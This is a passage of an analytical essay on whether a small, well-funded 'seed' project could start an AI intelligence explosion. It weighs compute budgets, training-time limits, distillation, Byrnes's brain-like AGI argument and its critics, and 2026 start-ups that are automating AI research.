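Companies' spending gives some idea of how much they value experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much research computing went into the final training runs of released models. They covered OpenAI and two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public.

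| Company | Research computing over a year | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the spending on research computing went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. For every dollar it spent on final runs, OpenAI spent about nine on other research computing, while Z.ai spent about seven and MiniMax more than three. The shares are uncertain, particularly for MiniMax, where one video model accounts for about 40% of the estimated training cost. They are also shares of spending rather than computation, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

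Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can learn what works from the leaders. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai spends about the same share on final runs as OpenAI. A seed project that budgets only for its final training run probably leaves out most of the cost.

These figures show that experiments are worth paying for when good researchers are scarce and expensive, but they do not settle whether chips and labour are substitutes. If AI made research labour nearly free, a company might design its experiments much more carefully and need fewer of them, or it might have many more ideas to test and want all the chips it could get.

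The AI researchers would also run on the same cluster as the experiments. If a small project uses more chips to run copies of its best model, it has fewer left to test those copies' ideas or train a successor. "Plentiful labour" therefore takes computing power too, although better algorithms reduce the amount over time.

### Training time and data

Money cannot easily shorten training time. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020. It expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027, at which point extending them further will no longer be worthwhile.

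A simple calculation shows why there is a limit even on a fixed cluster. Suppose that a project wants the best possible model on a certain date, and that algorithms improve at a continuous rate g. A run of length t has to use the algorithms available when it starts, so its effective computation is proportional to

t · e^(−gt)

This is largest when t = 1/g. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, g is about 1.1 and the best run lasts 11 months. If they improve ten times as fast, it lasts about a month.

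Long training runs would therefore not restrict an accelerating project to one new model a year. But on a fixed cluster, a run a tenth as long does a tenth of the computation. If the best algorithms depend on scale, they would help less in shorter runs.

Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues report that, after 2028, people will probably not add new text to the internet fast enough for AI to keep improving even at its present pace. This mainly affects large companies, since a small cluster could not process all the existing text. A seed project is more likely to lack specialised data, such as good examples of difficult research and realistic training tasks.

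Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Better filtering of web text seems to be a one-time gain, but developers may be able to keep producing more data for later stages of training, and AI could help.

### Ways around the shortage

The most important reply is that researchers can learn from small experiments. Developers already train a series of small models and use the trend to predict how a larger one will perform. Whitfill and Wu allow for this in their second version. If a test needs only a thousandth of the computation of the largest run, a company can run a thousand tests with the computation of that one run. But if that fraction never falls below a thousandth, the estimate of σ and the condition for acceleration stay the same. For small tests to change either, AI researchers would have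 to keep getting better at extrapolating from them.

Small tests have misled good researchers before. In 2020, a team at OpenAI used relatively small runs to work out how developers should divide computation between model size and training data. Later work found that the team had recommended too little data, partly because the runs were so small. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that following this advice at the scale of 2023 would have required 3.7 times as much computation for the same result. But later researchers corrected the mistake by running better experiments, and AIs doing research might make such corrections faster.

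Forethought adds that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a project can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability, because each needs half as much computing power. But it can't run more experiments near the size of its largest run, because the most capable model it can train has also improved. Forethought replies that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the world's capacity for such large experiments fell as the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips.

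This would be strong evidence that large experiments are unnecessary if the measured progress came from new discoveries, but the results of Gundlach and colleagues cast doubt on whether it did. If much of the progress came from using transformers at larger and larger scale, discovery could have slowed without anyone noticing. The historical record is therefore less reassuring for a project that cannot scale up.

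A project could also save computing power by starting with an open-weight model and improving it further, which avoids paying for the main training run, the most expensive stage. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would. But reasoning models also use more computation each time they run, so a cluster of a given size can run fewer of them as researchers. This kind of training may also depend on scale.

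A model can get training data from its own successful attempts at tasks that a machine can check, which include much of AI research. But generating those attempts also uses computing power.

A small project can also train on the output of a stronger model, a method usually called distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that uses 37 billion parameters at a time, solved 79.8% of the problems in a mathematics competition. After training on R1's output, a model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%, while one with 1.5 billion solved only 28.9%. Epoch AI thinks distillation may reduce the computing power a company needs several-fold, but doubts that it can make up for having ten times less. Distillation is mainly a way of catching up, and the owners of the strongest models can stop selling access to them.

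### What a fixed cluster could achieve

A seed project needs thinking to readily replace experiments and new algorithms to work at any scale. If both hold, a fixed cluster does not prevent an explosion. The project would start more slowly than a large company, but its progress would still accelerate if r were above 1, subject to the other limits on the loop.

If chips and labour are complements, the project gets a temporary burst instead. Its cluster and its largest run stay the same size, so it can always run the same number of tests relative to that run, but beyond some point more AI researchers add nothing. Suppose the ceiling is six times today's pace, the project reaches it immediately, and the growth rate then halves each time efficiency doubles (β = 1). If algorithms were improving threefold a year at the start, the project would return to its original pace after about nine months,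 having made about 20 months of progress. With a ceiling of 32 times today's pace, the burst would last less than 11 months and bring a little over three years of progress. That could be enough for a small project to make a remarkable product, or even to overtake a company that had not automated its research, but it would reach superintelligence only if it had started close.

Scale-dependent algorithms would be worse for the project, because its progress could stop while its AI researchers were still making discoveries. The project would then have to turn its early results into money for more chips, or find a learning method that needs much less computation.

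Forethought tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite these bottlenecks. It defines such an explosion as at least a hundred-thousandfold increase in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware. The odds should be lower for a seed project because, unlike a company with a large cluster, it can't test its ideas at scale before relying on them.

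## Whether a much cheaper kind of AI is waiting to be found

A seed project would not need more chips if it found a learning method that used its existing ones far more efficiently. The human brain suggests that such a method exists, because it runs on about 20 watts and learns from one person's experience, while developers train the largest language models on thousands of chips and more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes.

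The strongest case for a cheap route is Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), subtitled "Brain in a box in a basement". ("Foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff.) Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, expects a different kind of AI to replace language models. He calls it brain-like AGI, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can figure out almost anything a person can. His argument has six steps:

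1. The brain shows that a much more powerful learning algorithm is possible.
2. The genome is small, so the algorithm must be fairly simple.
3. Nobody has found it yet, and language models don't have it.
4. Training it from scratch to human level will take roughly one consumer graphics card.
5. Once it does anything impressive, another 0 to 30 person-years of research will turn it into superintelligence.
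6. The takeoff will therefore last between zero and two years, even if the AI does nothing to improve itself.

Byrnes guesses that this is 5 to 25 years away, but stresses that nobody knows. He expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train such a system once the method is public, so he has little hope for regulation.

### The brain as an existence proof

The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks it is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random and learns vision, language and mathematics from experience. The instructions for building the cortex have to fit in the genome, which holds about 750 megabytes and also specifies the rest of the body. Not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees, yet humans went on to invent farming, science and computers without further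 redesign of the brain.

A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours, without anyone redesigning their brain first. Byrnes infers that one AI design could likewise learn to work in new industries without people or AI having to adapt it to each one. Economists tend to assume that people will have to do this adapting, and many AI researchers assume that AI will do it.

An algorithm with a short description can still take a long time to find, even though the brain proves that efficient learning is physically possible. In reply to Byrnes, Ryan Greenblatt gave the example of modern language models, whose core would fit in a 30-page guide but took many years of research to develop. He also thinks the brain looks much more complex than a language model.

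It's also unclear whether the brain's algorithm is a different kind from those used in current AI. In *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, Gwern conjectures that the difference may lie in training. Brains may be like extremely large networks that make very big adjustments as they learn, so they perform poorly until late in training and memorise little, but end up generalising well. If so, a much cheaper AI could use a familiar kind of network, and a project might miss it by stopping runs that look unpromising too early.

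*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay, argues that comparisons between people and AI are often unfair. For example, a teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already had nearly two decades of general training. Byrnes accepts this about driving, but says his point was that no existing AI is generally intelligent. Two decades of experience also contain far less language than a modern model's training data, so a large gap remains even after counting those years.

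### From first signs to superintelligence

If the work could be divided perfectly, a seed project with 300 people could do 30 person-years of research in about five weeks. Byrnes contrasts his figure with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. He says its forecasters expect crossing the same gap to take millions of person-years.

Byrnes explains the difference by pointing out that language models learn mainly by imitating people, which makes them useful early on but limits how easily they can go beyond what people know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, like AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Most of the work in building such a program is getting it to the level of a skilled player, after which it takes very little to get it far beyond any human. Byrnes expects most of the difficulty to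 come before anyone outside the field takes notice. After that, developers could make the AI larger and faster, run many copies, and look up any missing details in some 100,000 neuroscience papers.

Recalcitrance in Bostrom's ratio would be low, so ordinary research effort would be enough for a fast takeoff. In the fastest case, a single training run could take an AI from irrelevance to superintelligence within a week. Recursive self-improvement might shorten the process, but Byrnes doesn't think it would matter much, because an AI that was excellent at AI research would already be excellent at nearly everything else. The second step of the seed project's claim would then be unnecessary, because the gains would not have to compound. There would also be much less reason to build a seed AI in Yudkowsky's sense.

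Greenblatt expects worse versions to come first. More than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will probably use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates a good deal of AI research. Developers could also combine early versions with language models, making the change more gradual. Even Go programs took years to pass through the range of human ability. Based on AlphaGo Zero's training, Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. A project could scale up that much if it started with one graphics card, but not if it had already spent most of its budget.

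Byrnes replies that adding imitation would probably make a brain-like AI worse. Someone who hears a confusing remark asks what it means, whereas a language model trained on the remark learns to repeat it.

Another commenter argued that evolution keeps only changes that help straight away, so the brain should contain many separately useful innovations, perhaps 20, and researchers may have to find them one at a time. A third pointed out that copying an existing machine is different. If people take apart a modern steam engine and reproduce it piece by piece, the copy may not work at all until they add the last piece.

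Byrnes answers that a system with only some of the pieces would not impress anyone. This is plausible, but it shows how much his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years depends on where he starts counting. He starts when the new AI can do impressive things that language models can't. As language models improve, that point moves closer to superintelligence, and the remaining work shrinks even if the whole project is as hard as before. A seed project would have to do the earlier work too. Byrnes says this is most of the work, and researchers have already spent decades and billions of dollars on it without success.

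### What a lifetime of learning would cost

Byrnes expects training to take a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Ten H100s, which are common data-centre chips made by Nvidia, could do that in about 23 days at full speed, which roughly fits his guess of "a couple weeks".

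One reply uses a higher figure of 3 × 10²³ operations for a human lifetime, which is what a brain would perform in 32 years (about a billion seconds) at 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The commenter put the cost of this computation at about $200,000 in mid-2025 and expected it to fall to $30,000 within five years.

If the computation one can buy for a dollar grows by 30% a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the trend, the price should have fallen to about $135,000 by December 2026. But actual rental prices give a higher figure:

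1. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that, each chip performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour.
2. At this speed, 3 × 10²³ operations take about 208,000 chip-hours.
3. In early 2026, an H100 cost about $3 an hour to rent, so the run would cost about $630,000.

Even at full speed, it would cost about $250,000. The original figure therefore assumed cheaper or faster computing than this.

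Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, puts the equivalent of a human lifetime at 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations on today's kind of chip. His figure is higher partly because these chips calculate much faster than they can fetch numbers from memory, and a brain-like network might need to fetch numbers constantly. At the same prices, the estimates compare as follows:

| Estimate | Operations | Cost of one run | Runs for $1 billion |
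|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 2 × 10²² | $42,000 | 24,000 |
| Reply to Byrnes | 3 × 10²³ | $630,000 | 1,600 |
| Cannell, low | 10²⁴ | $2.1 million | 480 |
| Cannell, high | 10²⁶ | $210 million | fewer than 5 |

A seed project could afford a run at any of these prices, but it would have to spend most of its money on things other than the one successful run.

First, the estimate leaves out evolution. A child starts learning with a brain design that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and the project would have to find an equivalent. When someone asked why the estimate wasn't closer to the computation evolution used, the commenter agreed to give that possibility some weight, but less, because evolution is extremely inefficient. Researchers can also take hints from the finished brain, which evolution could not do.

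Failed experiments cost money too. If a project spends nine dollars on other research computing for each dollar on final training runs, as OpenAI did, the whole research programme behind the $630,000 run would cost about $6 million. But OpenAI already knows what kind of algorithm it is training. A search for an unknown kind could take far more attempts, and nobody knows how many.

The first version that works is also unlikely to be as efficient as the brain. Greenblatt imagines one that needs a thousand times as much computation as a human lifetime. If a lifetime takes 3 × 10²³ operations, a single run would cost about $630 million. The project could spend most of its money proving that the method worked, and a large company could then easily repeat the run.

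The commenter who proposed the $200,000 figure did not treat it as a forecast. In the commenter's view, cheap computing and the growth of AI research should not alone raise the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%.

Costs could also fall a lot without a new kind of AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computation needed to match an existing level of capability will fall about 20-fold in a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. At the central estimate, a $1 billion training run would cost $50 million a year later. This would help a small project repeat what a large company had already done, but would not help it reach a new level of capability first.

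### Why nobody has found it yet

The money at stake is a reason to expect that somebody would already have found a much better method if one existed. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with great profit potential. But he points out that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that Bitcoin could probably have appeared years earlier.

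His other example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Nobody had proved it, despite a million-dollar prize, although the proof might turn out to be short and elegant. A month after Byrnes's post, Willison (2025) quoted the mathematician Daniel Litt, who thought an AI-generated proof was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. AI helped to prove the hypothesis sixteen months later, in November 2026.

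The proof is consistent with Byrnes's point, because the problem did go unsolved for more than 160 years despite a great deal of effort, but it changes what the example suggests about the future. If AI can solve problems that generations of mathematicians couldn't, it might also find a learning algorithm that neuroscientists have missed. The comparison isn't exact, since mathematicians knew what they had to prove and can check a proof, while no one can write down what the missing algorithm should look like. Researchers can only train a candidate and see how well it learns. But if training takes as little compute as Byrnes thinks, AI agents could try a huge number of candidates.

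Existing alternatives to the transformer give a more specific reason to doubt that a much cheaper kind of AI is waiting to be found. A commenter lists several, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, that can match the transformer's performance but don't greatly exceed it, which suggests that architecture matters less than scale and data. Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) supports the same conclusion, though it rests mostly on experience rather than detailed evidence. However, all these networks learn in much the same way, by predicting text, so their similar results may reflect a limit of that approach. The results are good evidence against finding a much cheaper AI by making small changes to language models, but weak evidence against the kind of AI Byrnes has in mind.

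### Whether the brain leaves much room for improvement

Cannell thinks no such leap is left. He relies on the concept of a Pareto frontier, the set of designs that cannot be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. A heavier car is safer, for example, but uses more fuel. A young field can improve its designs in every respect at once, but as it matures, it mostly has to trade one advantage for another. Cannell believes the brain is close to its frontier.

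Part of his argument concerns energy. Yudkowsky had written that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than physics allows. Cannell calculates that making it a million times more efficient would leave about one electronvolt for each operation at a synapse (a connection between nerve cells), which is too little for any ordinary chip to compute reliably. The calculation may well be right, but Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on an AI that uses less energy than the brain. A project could give its AI a thousand times as much power as the brain uses, and the electricity would still cost little.

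The argument about software is more damaging. Over hundreds of millions of years, evolution arrived at similar general solutions in several distant lineages, and AI researchers have now rediscovered them as neural networks. Cannell estimates that training GPT-4 took about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, and he calls the result "proto-AGI". If today's networks already get roughly as much out of each operation as the brain does, there is no thousandfold reduction in computation left to find.

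The models of 2026 give Byrnes some support. Their training used far more computation than GPT-4's, yet they are still worse than people at tasks that depend on judgement, so the brain may be getting something extra from its computation. But the comparison is very imperfect, because the same models know much more than any person and beat almost everyone at mathematics.

Cannell and Byrnes both think that engineers quickly get close to the best that a given method and set of chips can do. Cannell's example is video games, where programmers soon made full use of each new generation of hardware, and nobody will ever get a modern game engine to run on an old Atari console. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, makes a similar argument about language models, estimating that better learning algorithms, apart from the transformer, have improved training efficiency less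 than tenfold since 2018.

As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. He suggests that this reduction could come from a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from better use of the chips and 8 from better data. He chose these factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

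Cannell and Byrnes start from the same premise, but Cannell infers that no big improvement remains, while Byrnes infers that the next method will reach its full power very soon after somebody discovers it. The history of language models can't settle this, because it is weak evidence about a method nobody has tried. Byrnes doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence either way.

### Byrnes's predictions against the results of 2026

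Another objection is that language models will reach superintelligence before anyone finds an alternative. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that they never would, whatever developers added to them. It is too early to tell whether he was right, but two of his narrower claims have held up poorly.

He expected language models to remain research aids, like Google or a programming library, and not to become autonomous researchers. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. They are not yet fully autonomous researchers, but the comparison no longer seems reasonable.

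Byrnes also described existing human knowledge as a "natural ceiling" for systems that learn by imitation. In August 2026, Willison (2026) described how an OpenAI model had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. Each solution cost less than $2,000, though OpenAI did not say how often the model had failed on other problems. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) notes that an earlier Anthropic result on the Riemann hypothesis began when a non-mathematician on its staff asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it. METR warns that such simple prompts can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer. Even so, these systems are no longer well described as limited to what people already know.

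In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), written before the Riemann proof, Byrnes argues that LLMs still depend mainly on what people have written. In his invented example, an untrained model has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of solving a task. Imitating human text raises this to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. The first step doubles the chance of success about 322 times, and the second only about 10 times.

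Those last ten doublings turn a useless model into a reliable one, as Byrnes acknowledges. They also matter more on longer tasks. A model that gets each step right 10% of the time will almost never complete a solution that takes 20 correct steps in a row. If reinforcement learning raises that rate to 95%, the model will succeed more than a third of the time. Byrnes would not call this a new way of solving problems, but the distinction hardly matters to anyone who wants the solution.

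Byrnes has a better argument that language models are still limited. Mathematicians can understand the new AI proofs using concepts they already know or can find in textbooks. The two centuries of work that led from early number theory to the Langlands program, a vast web of conjectures connecting distant parts of mathematics, built up a large body of new concepts. AlphaZero built up a comparable body of knowledge about Go in a 72-hour training run, and Byrnes sees no sign of language models doing so in mathematics or science.

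His central view has therefore hardly changed. In 2026 he still wrote that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models can't, "not now and not ever". But he no longer says that the models will plateau, because they may keep improving in some respects, as chess programs have. He remains confident that they could not wipe out humanity and then advance technology by centuries on their own. He still doubts that they could wipe out humanity at all, but is less confident about that. He also admits that it is hard to predict specifically what future models will be unable to do because of this supposed limit. This makes his view harder to refute than it was in 2025, and less useful for planning.

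Even if language models can't reach superintelligence themselves, they might discover a method that can. Byrnes doubts this too, but says he isn't sure he cares, because he is concerned with what happens after the discovery. It matters a great deal to a seed project, because the largest companies could use their models to search for a cheaper algorithm on a scale that a few hundred people could not match. The project would have to find the algorithm before those models were good enough to discover it, or have an insight that the models had not produced.

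One commenter put the chance of Byrnes's scenario at about 3%. In that scenario, a team with less computing power than 32 H100s turns an unimpressive system into a superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. Renting 32 H100s costs less than $1 million a year, and a seed project could afford hundreds of times as many and take much longer than two weeks. Its chance of finding a much cheaper kind of AI first should therefore be higher than 3%, but every improvement in the companies' own models reduces that chance.

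## What a few hundred million dollars buys

In 1998, Yudkowsky guessed that a seed AI would cost about a billion dollars. In 2026, several small companies each raised roughly that much to build AI that improves AI. *半年砸进200亿元，顶级资本正在疯狂下注* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅), reports that investors put more than $5 billion into such start-ups between January and mid-October. Four of the best funded, Recursive Superintelligence, Mirendil, Discovery Loop and Ineffable Intelligence, have small teams and between $650 million and $1.2 billion each. That makes them comparable in size to a seed AI project, though their methods may turn out to be different.

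### Four start-ups and what they have shown

Recursive Superintelligence states the aim most plainly. When it came out of stealth in May, it had $650 million, fewer than 30 employees and no product, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026). Its chief executive, Richard Socher, used to be chief scientist at Salesforce, and one of its co-founders, Jeff Clune, worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine. GV, one of its main investors, reduces the company's thesis in *Recursive Superintelligence* to the premises that AI is code and that AI can now write code. The first premise is only half true, because a trained model's parameters are not code.

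The company's research system, the Eureka Machine, proposes an idea, tests it and uses the result to choose the next one. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (June 2026) reports record results on three small tests: training a language model on a fixed budget, training a small model as fast as possible, and speeding up routines for graphics chips. The company then tried the system on a whole model. *Introducing Flint* describes a coding model with 40 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active for each token. People and agents built it from scratch in under four months. The Eureka Machine searched for the best design, found an unusual way to compress the trained model, and wrote the low-level code that lets the model produce more than 125 tokens a second on a laptop.

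On coding benchmarks, Flint beats other models of its type with fewer than 50 billion parameters. But Recursive warns that it may need more guidance than the larger closed models, so it would be an odd choice to run the Eureka Machine. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, Flint is X and the Eureka Machine is I, and the company has shown only that its I can produce a good X. Recursive wants a research process that improves with each model it produces, and calls Flint the starting point. Socher told a conference in December that people still define the rewards and environments in which the company's AI improves itself (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself*).

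Mirendil has come closer to a loop. Its founders, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, left Anthropic in December 2025. Dina (2026) reports in *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* that they want to sell other organisations the kind of automated research that the largest labs keep for themselves. The company raised $200 million in June and another $1 billion in November. Mirendil (2026) describes itself as a small team but does not say how many people it has.

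In Mirendil's main demonstration, one researcher working with agents pretrained a coding model, Mirendil-Base, in three and a half months for less than $10 million in computing. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) says this covers running the agents, data processing and preliminary experiments as well as the final run. The agents wrote more than 99% of the code, while the researcher decided which ideas to pursue and which results to trust. In the company's own comparison of five models, Mirendil-Base had the second-best average at predicting code from seven outside repositories. That is a narrower skill than fixing software, let alone doing research.

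Mirendil then trained this model further into Fern, which is meant for coding and research. Fern can run on Lor, a platform that coordinates hundreds of agents for days at a time and that the company uses for its own work. So agents have helped build a model that can now power agents. But Mirendil has not published a comparison of how well Fern and the earlier agents improve models on equal budgets, so it has not shown that Fern is better at this than the agents that helped build it. The team says Mirendil-Base is still some way from fully automated self-improvement, according to *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese site DoNews.

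Jeff Dean, previously chief scientist of Google DeepMind, founded a newer company, Discovery Loop, in August with three other well-known Google researchers and engineers. In December, *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) announced $1.2 billion in funding, a team of 43 and more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", in which agents work on the company's models and infrastructure. Dean writes that the company is "starting to close the loop" and is at least ten times as productive per person as other workplaces the team has seen, but he does not say what he measured. The number of loops means little unless we know how many of them helped, since AIDE², for example, tried 99 rewrites in its main run and kept only seven. Discovery Loop's stated goal is to solve problems in machine learning, science and engineering, with self-improvement as a means.

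The least is known about Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo. It raised $1.1 billion in its first round, partly from the British government's sovereign AI fund. The Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅) counts it among the self-improvement start-ups, and says these typically had 20 or 30 people and no product when they raised their first large sums. Silver has long favoured AI that learns from its own experience instead of human text. This approach sounds closer to Byrnes's search for a better learning method than to a seed AI that redesigns itself.

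Recursive and Mirendil therefore have the strongest claim to be aiming at self-improvement, with Discovery Loop close behind. 虎嗅 concluded in October that no company had closed the self-improvement loop. This is still true, although Flint and Fern have appeared since.

### From dollars to operations

Recursive put most of its money into chips. In July it committed about $410 million, nearly two thirds of what it had raised, to a contract with Amazon Web Services that runs for several years. The company called this the smallest such deal it would sign, according to Dina (2026), in *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal*. One can convert the money into computation in three steps:

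1. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ in an hour.
2. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $410 million rents 164 million chip-hours.
3. Multiplying the two gives about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

That price is a little low for 2026, since an H100 cost about $3 an hour early in the year. As another check, *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from Magic, another small lab, reports the cost of two training runs on newer Nvidia chips. The run of 1.58 × 10²³ operations cost about $0.5 million, and the run of 1.63 × 10²⁴ cost about $4 million.

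| Basis for the price | Operations for $410 million | Compared with training GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 per chip-hour | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 12 times |
| $3 per chip-hour | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 10 times |
| Magic's larger run | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 8 times |
| Magic's smaller run | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 6 times |

No project could spend its whole budget on a single training run. Ricursive Intelligence, a chip-design company, gives a rare full account of costs in *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*. It spent $32 million developing and training the 65-billion-parameter model, including all the experiments. The final pretraining run used 12 trillion tokens and took about 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. At $3 per chip-hour, that run would cost roughly $10 million, or about 30% of the total.

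If Recursive spent the same share of its contract on one run, it could afford 6 × 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as training GPT-4 took. If it spent only a tenth, as OpenAI did on the final runs of its released models, it could afford no more operations than GPT-4's training used. Better algorithms would now get far more out of that computation, but everyone else would benefit from them too.

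The leading companies no longer say how large their training runs are, so their spending is the best comparison. Ricursive Intelligence cites a 2024 interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a frontier model could cost up to $1 billion to train, and projected $10 billion to $100 billion by 2026 or 2027. At $3 per chip-hour, $1 billion buys 4.8 × 10²⁶ operations, more than twice Recursive's entire contract, and $10 billion buys 24 times the contract. Actual runs may have cost less than Amodei projected, but Recursive could not afford even the 2024 figure.

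The gap in yearly research budgets is wider. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in the year that Denain and Wu examined. If Recursive's contract lasts three years, it is worth $137 million a year, less than 3% of OpenAI's spending. That would keep about 5,200 chips running, while the largest labs' training clusters have hundreds of thousands, according to 杨. OpenAI's computing budget was growing 3.7-fold a year, and after one more year of that growth, Recursive's yearly spending would be less than 1% of OpenAI's.

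Even companies outside the top group spend much more. Reflection, an American developer of open-weight models, reportedly committed to spending $150 million a month on computing. At that rate, the value of Recursive's contract would cover less than three months.

### Why cheaper AI does not bring the frontier closer

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given level of AI capability falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. If costs keep falling 13-fold a year, something that costs $10 billion today would cost $770 million in a year and $59 million in two, so a small project might only have to wait.

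But the large companies buy at the same falling prices. Suppose that training costs also fall 13-fold a year, that a leader spends L on its best model each year, and that a small project spends B. The project can afford the leader's current model after

ln(L/B) ÷ ln 13 years

A project with $410 million would trail a leader with $1 billion by about four months. It would trail one with $10 billion by 15 months and one with $100 billion by 26 months. By the time the project reaches the leader's earlier position, the leader has spent the same sum again at the new, lower prices and is just as far ahead. If the leader's budget keeps growing, the delay gets longer. If prices fell faster, the delay would be shorter, but more progress would happen in each month.

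The formula makes two assumptions that favor the small project. It assumes that training costs fall as fast as Epoch AI's figure, which mainly measures the cost of using models. Training costs may not fall that fast, although MIRI's central estimate for the fall in training computation is even higher, at 20-fold a year. The formula also assumes that the project can spend its whole budget on one model. Some of the fall in cost depends on a leader having reached the same capability first, since others can then train on its model's output and copy methods that work. There is no such price history for superintelligence, because nobody has built it.

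Falling prices would matter much more if a fixed level of ability were enough to start an intelligence explosion. A seed at that level would keep getting cheaper until a project with $410 million could afford one, and later a project with $10 million. By then the largest companies would have had such a seed for months or years, so a small project could be the first to start an explosion only if those companies had tried and failed or had chosen not to try.

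### Borrowed models and rented researchers

A project can start from an open-weight model without paying for it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model in early December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public release. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

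Three months is very little. It corresponds to about 3.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and figures from Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a developer could gain that much with about 1.7 times as much training compute. But the comparison leaves out the models that leading companies have not yet released, which are the ones they use for their research. Models with equal benchmark scores may also differ in research judgement, which benchmarks measure poorly.

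Recursive, Mirendil, Magic and Ricursive Intelligence all trained models from scratch instead of starting from a downloaded one. A downloaded model's architecture and pretraining are already fixed, so a project that starts from one can work only on the later stages of training and the surrounding software. Downloaded models also rarely come with the data and full recipe used to make them. An open recipe may be more useful to a seed project than an open model. Ricursive began with the published recipe for Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and improved it in a series of small training runs. By its own measurements on models with 4 billion parameters, the improved recipe needed up to 16 times less computation than the original to predict code equally well.

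A project can rent frontier models to do the work of research staff. If each of the 25 people at Recursive used $2,400 of AI a day, as much as OpenAI's median researcher, it would cost $15 million over a year of 250 working days. At the $23,000 a day that OpenAI's heaviest users reached, it would cost $144 million, about as much as a year of Recursive's chips.

A seed project could also afford thousands of small experiments like those in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. In its 153 runs, 18 frontier models worked without supervision on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun. Each run had eight chips for up to eight days, which would cost at most about $4,600 at $3 per chip-hour, plus the cost of the model doing the research.

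However, renting gives a project no advantage over others who rent the same models, and it leaves the project dependent on companies it hopes to overtake. These companies can use their newest models before anyone else. Dina writes that their terms of service also bar outsiders from using the models to run this kind of loop. This is a good reason for Mirendil to train its own research model, even if it is weaker than one it could rent.

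### Ideas against scale

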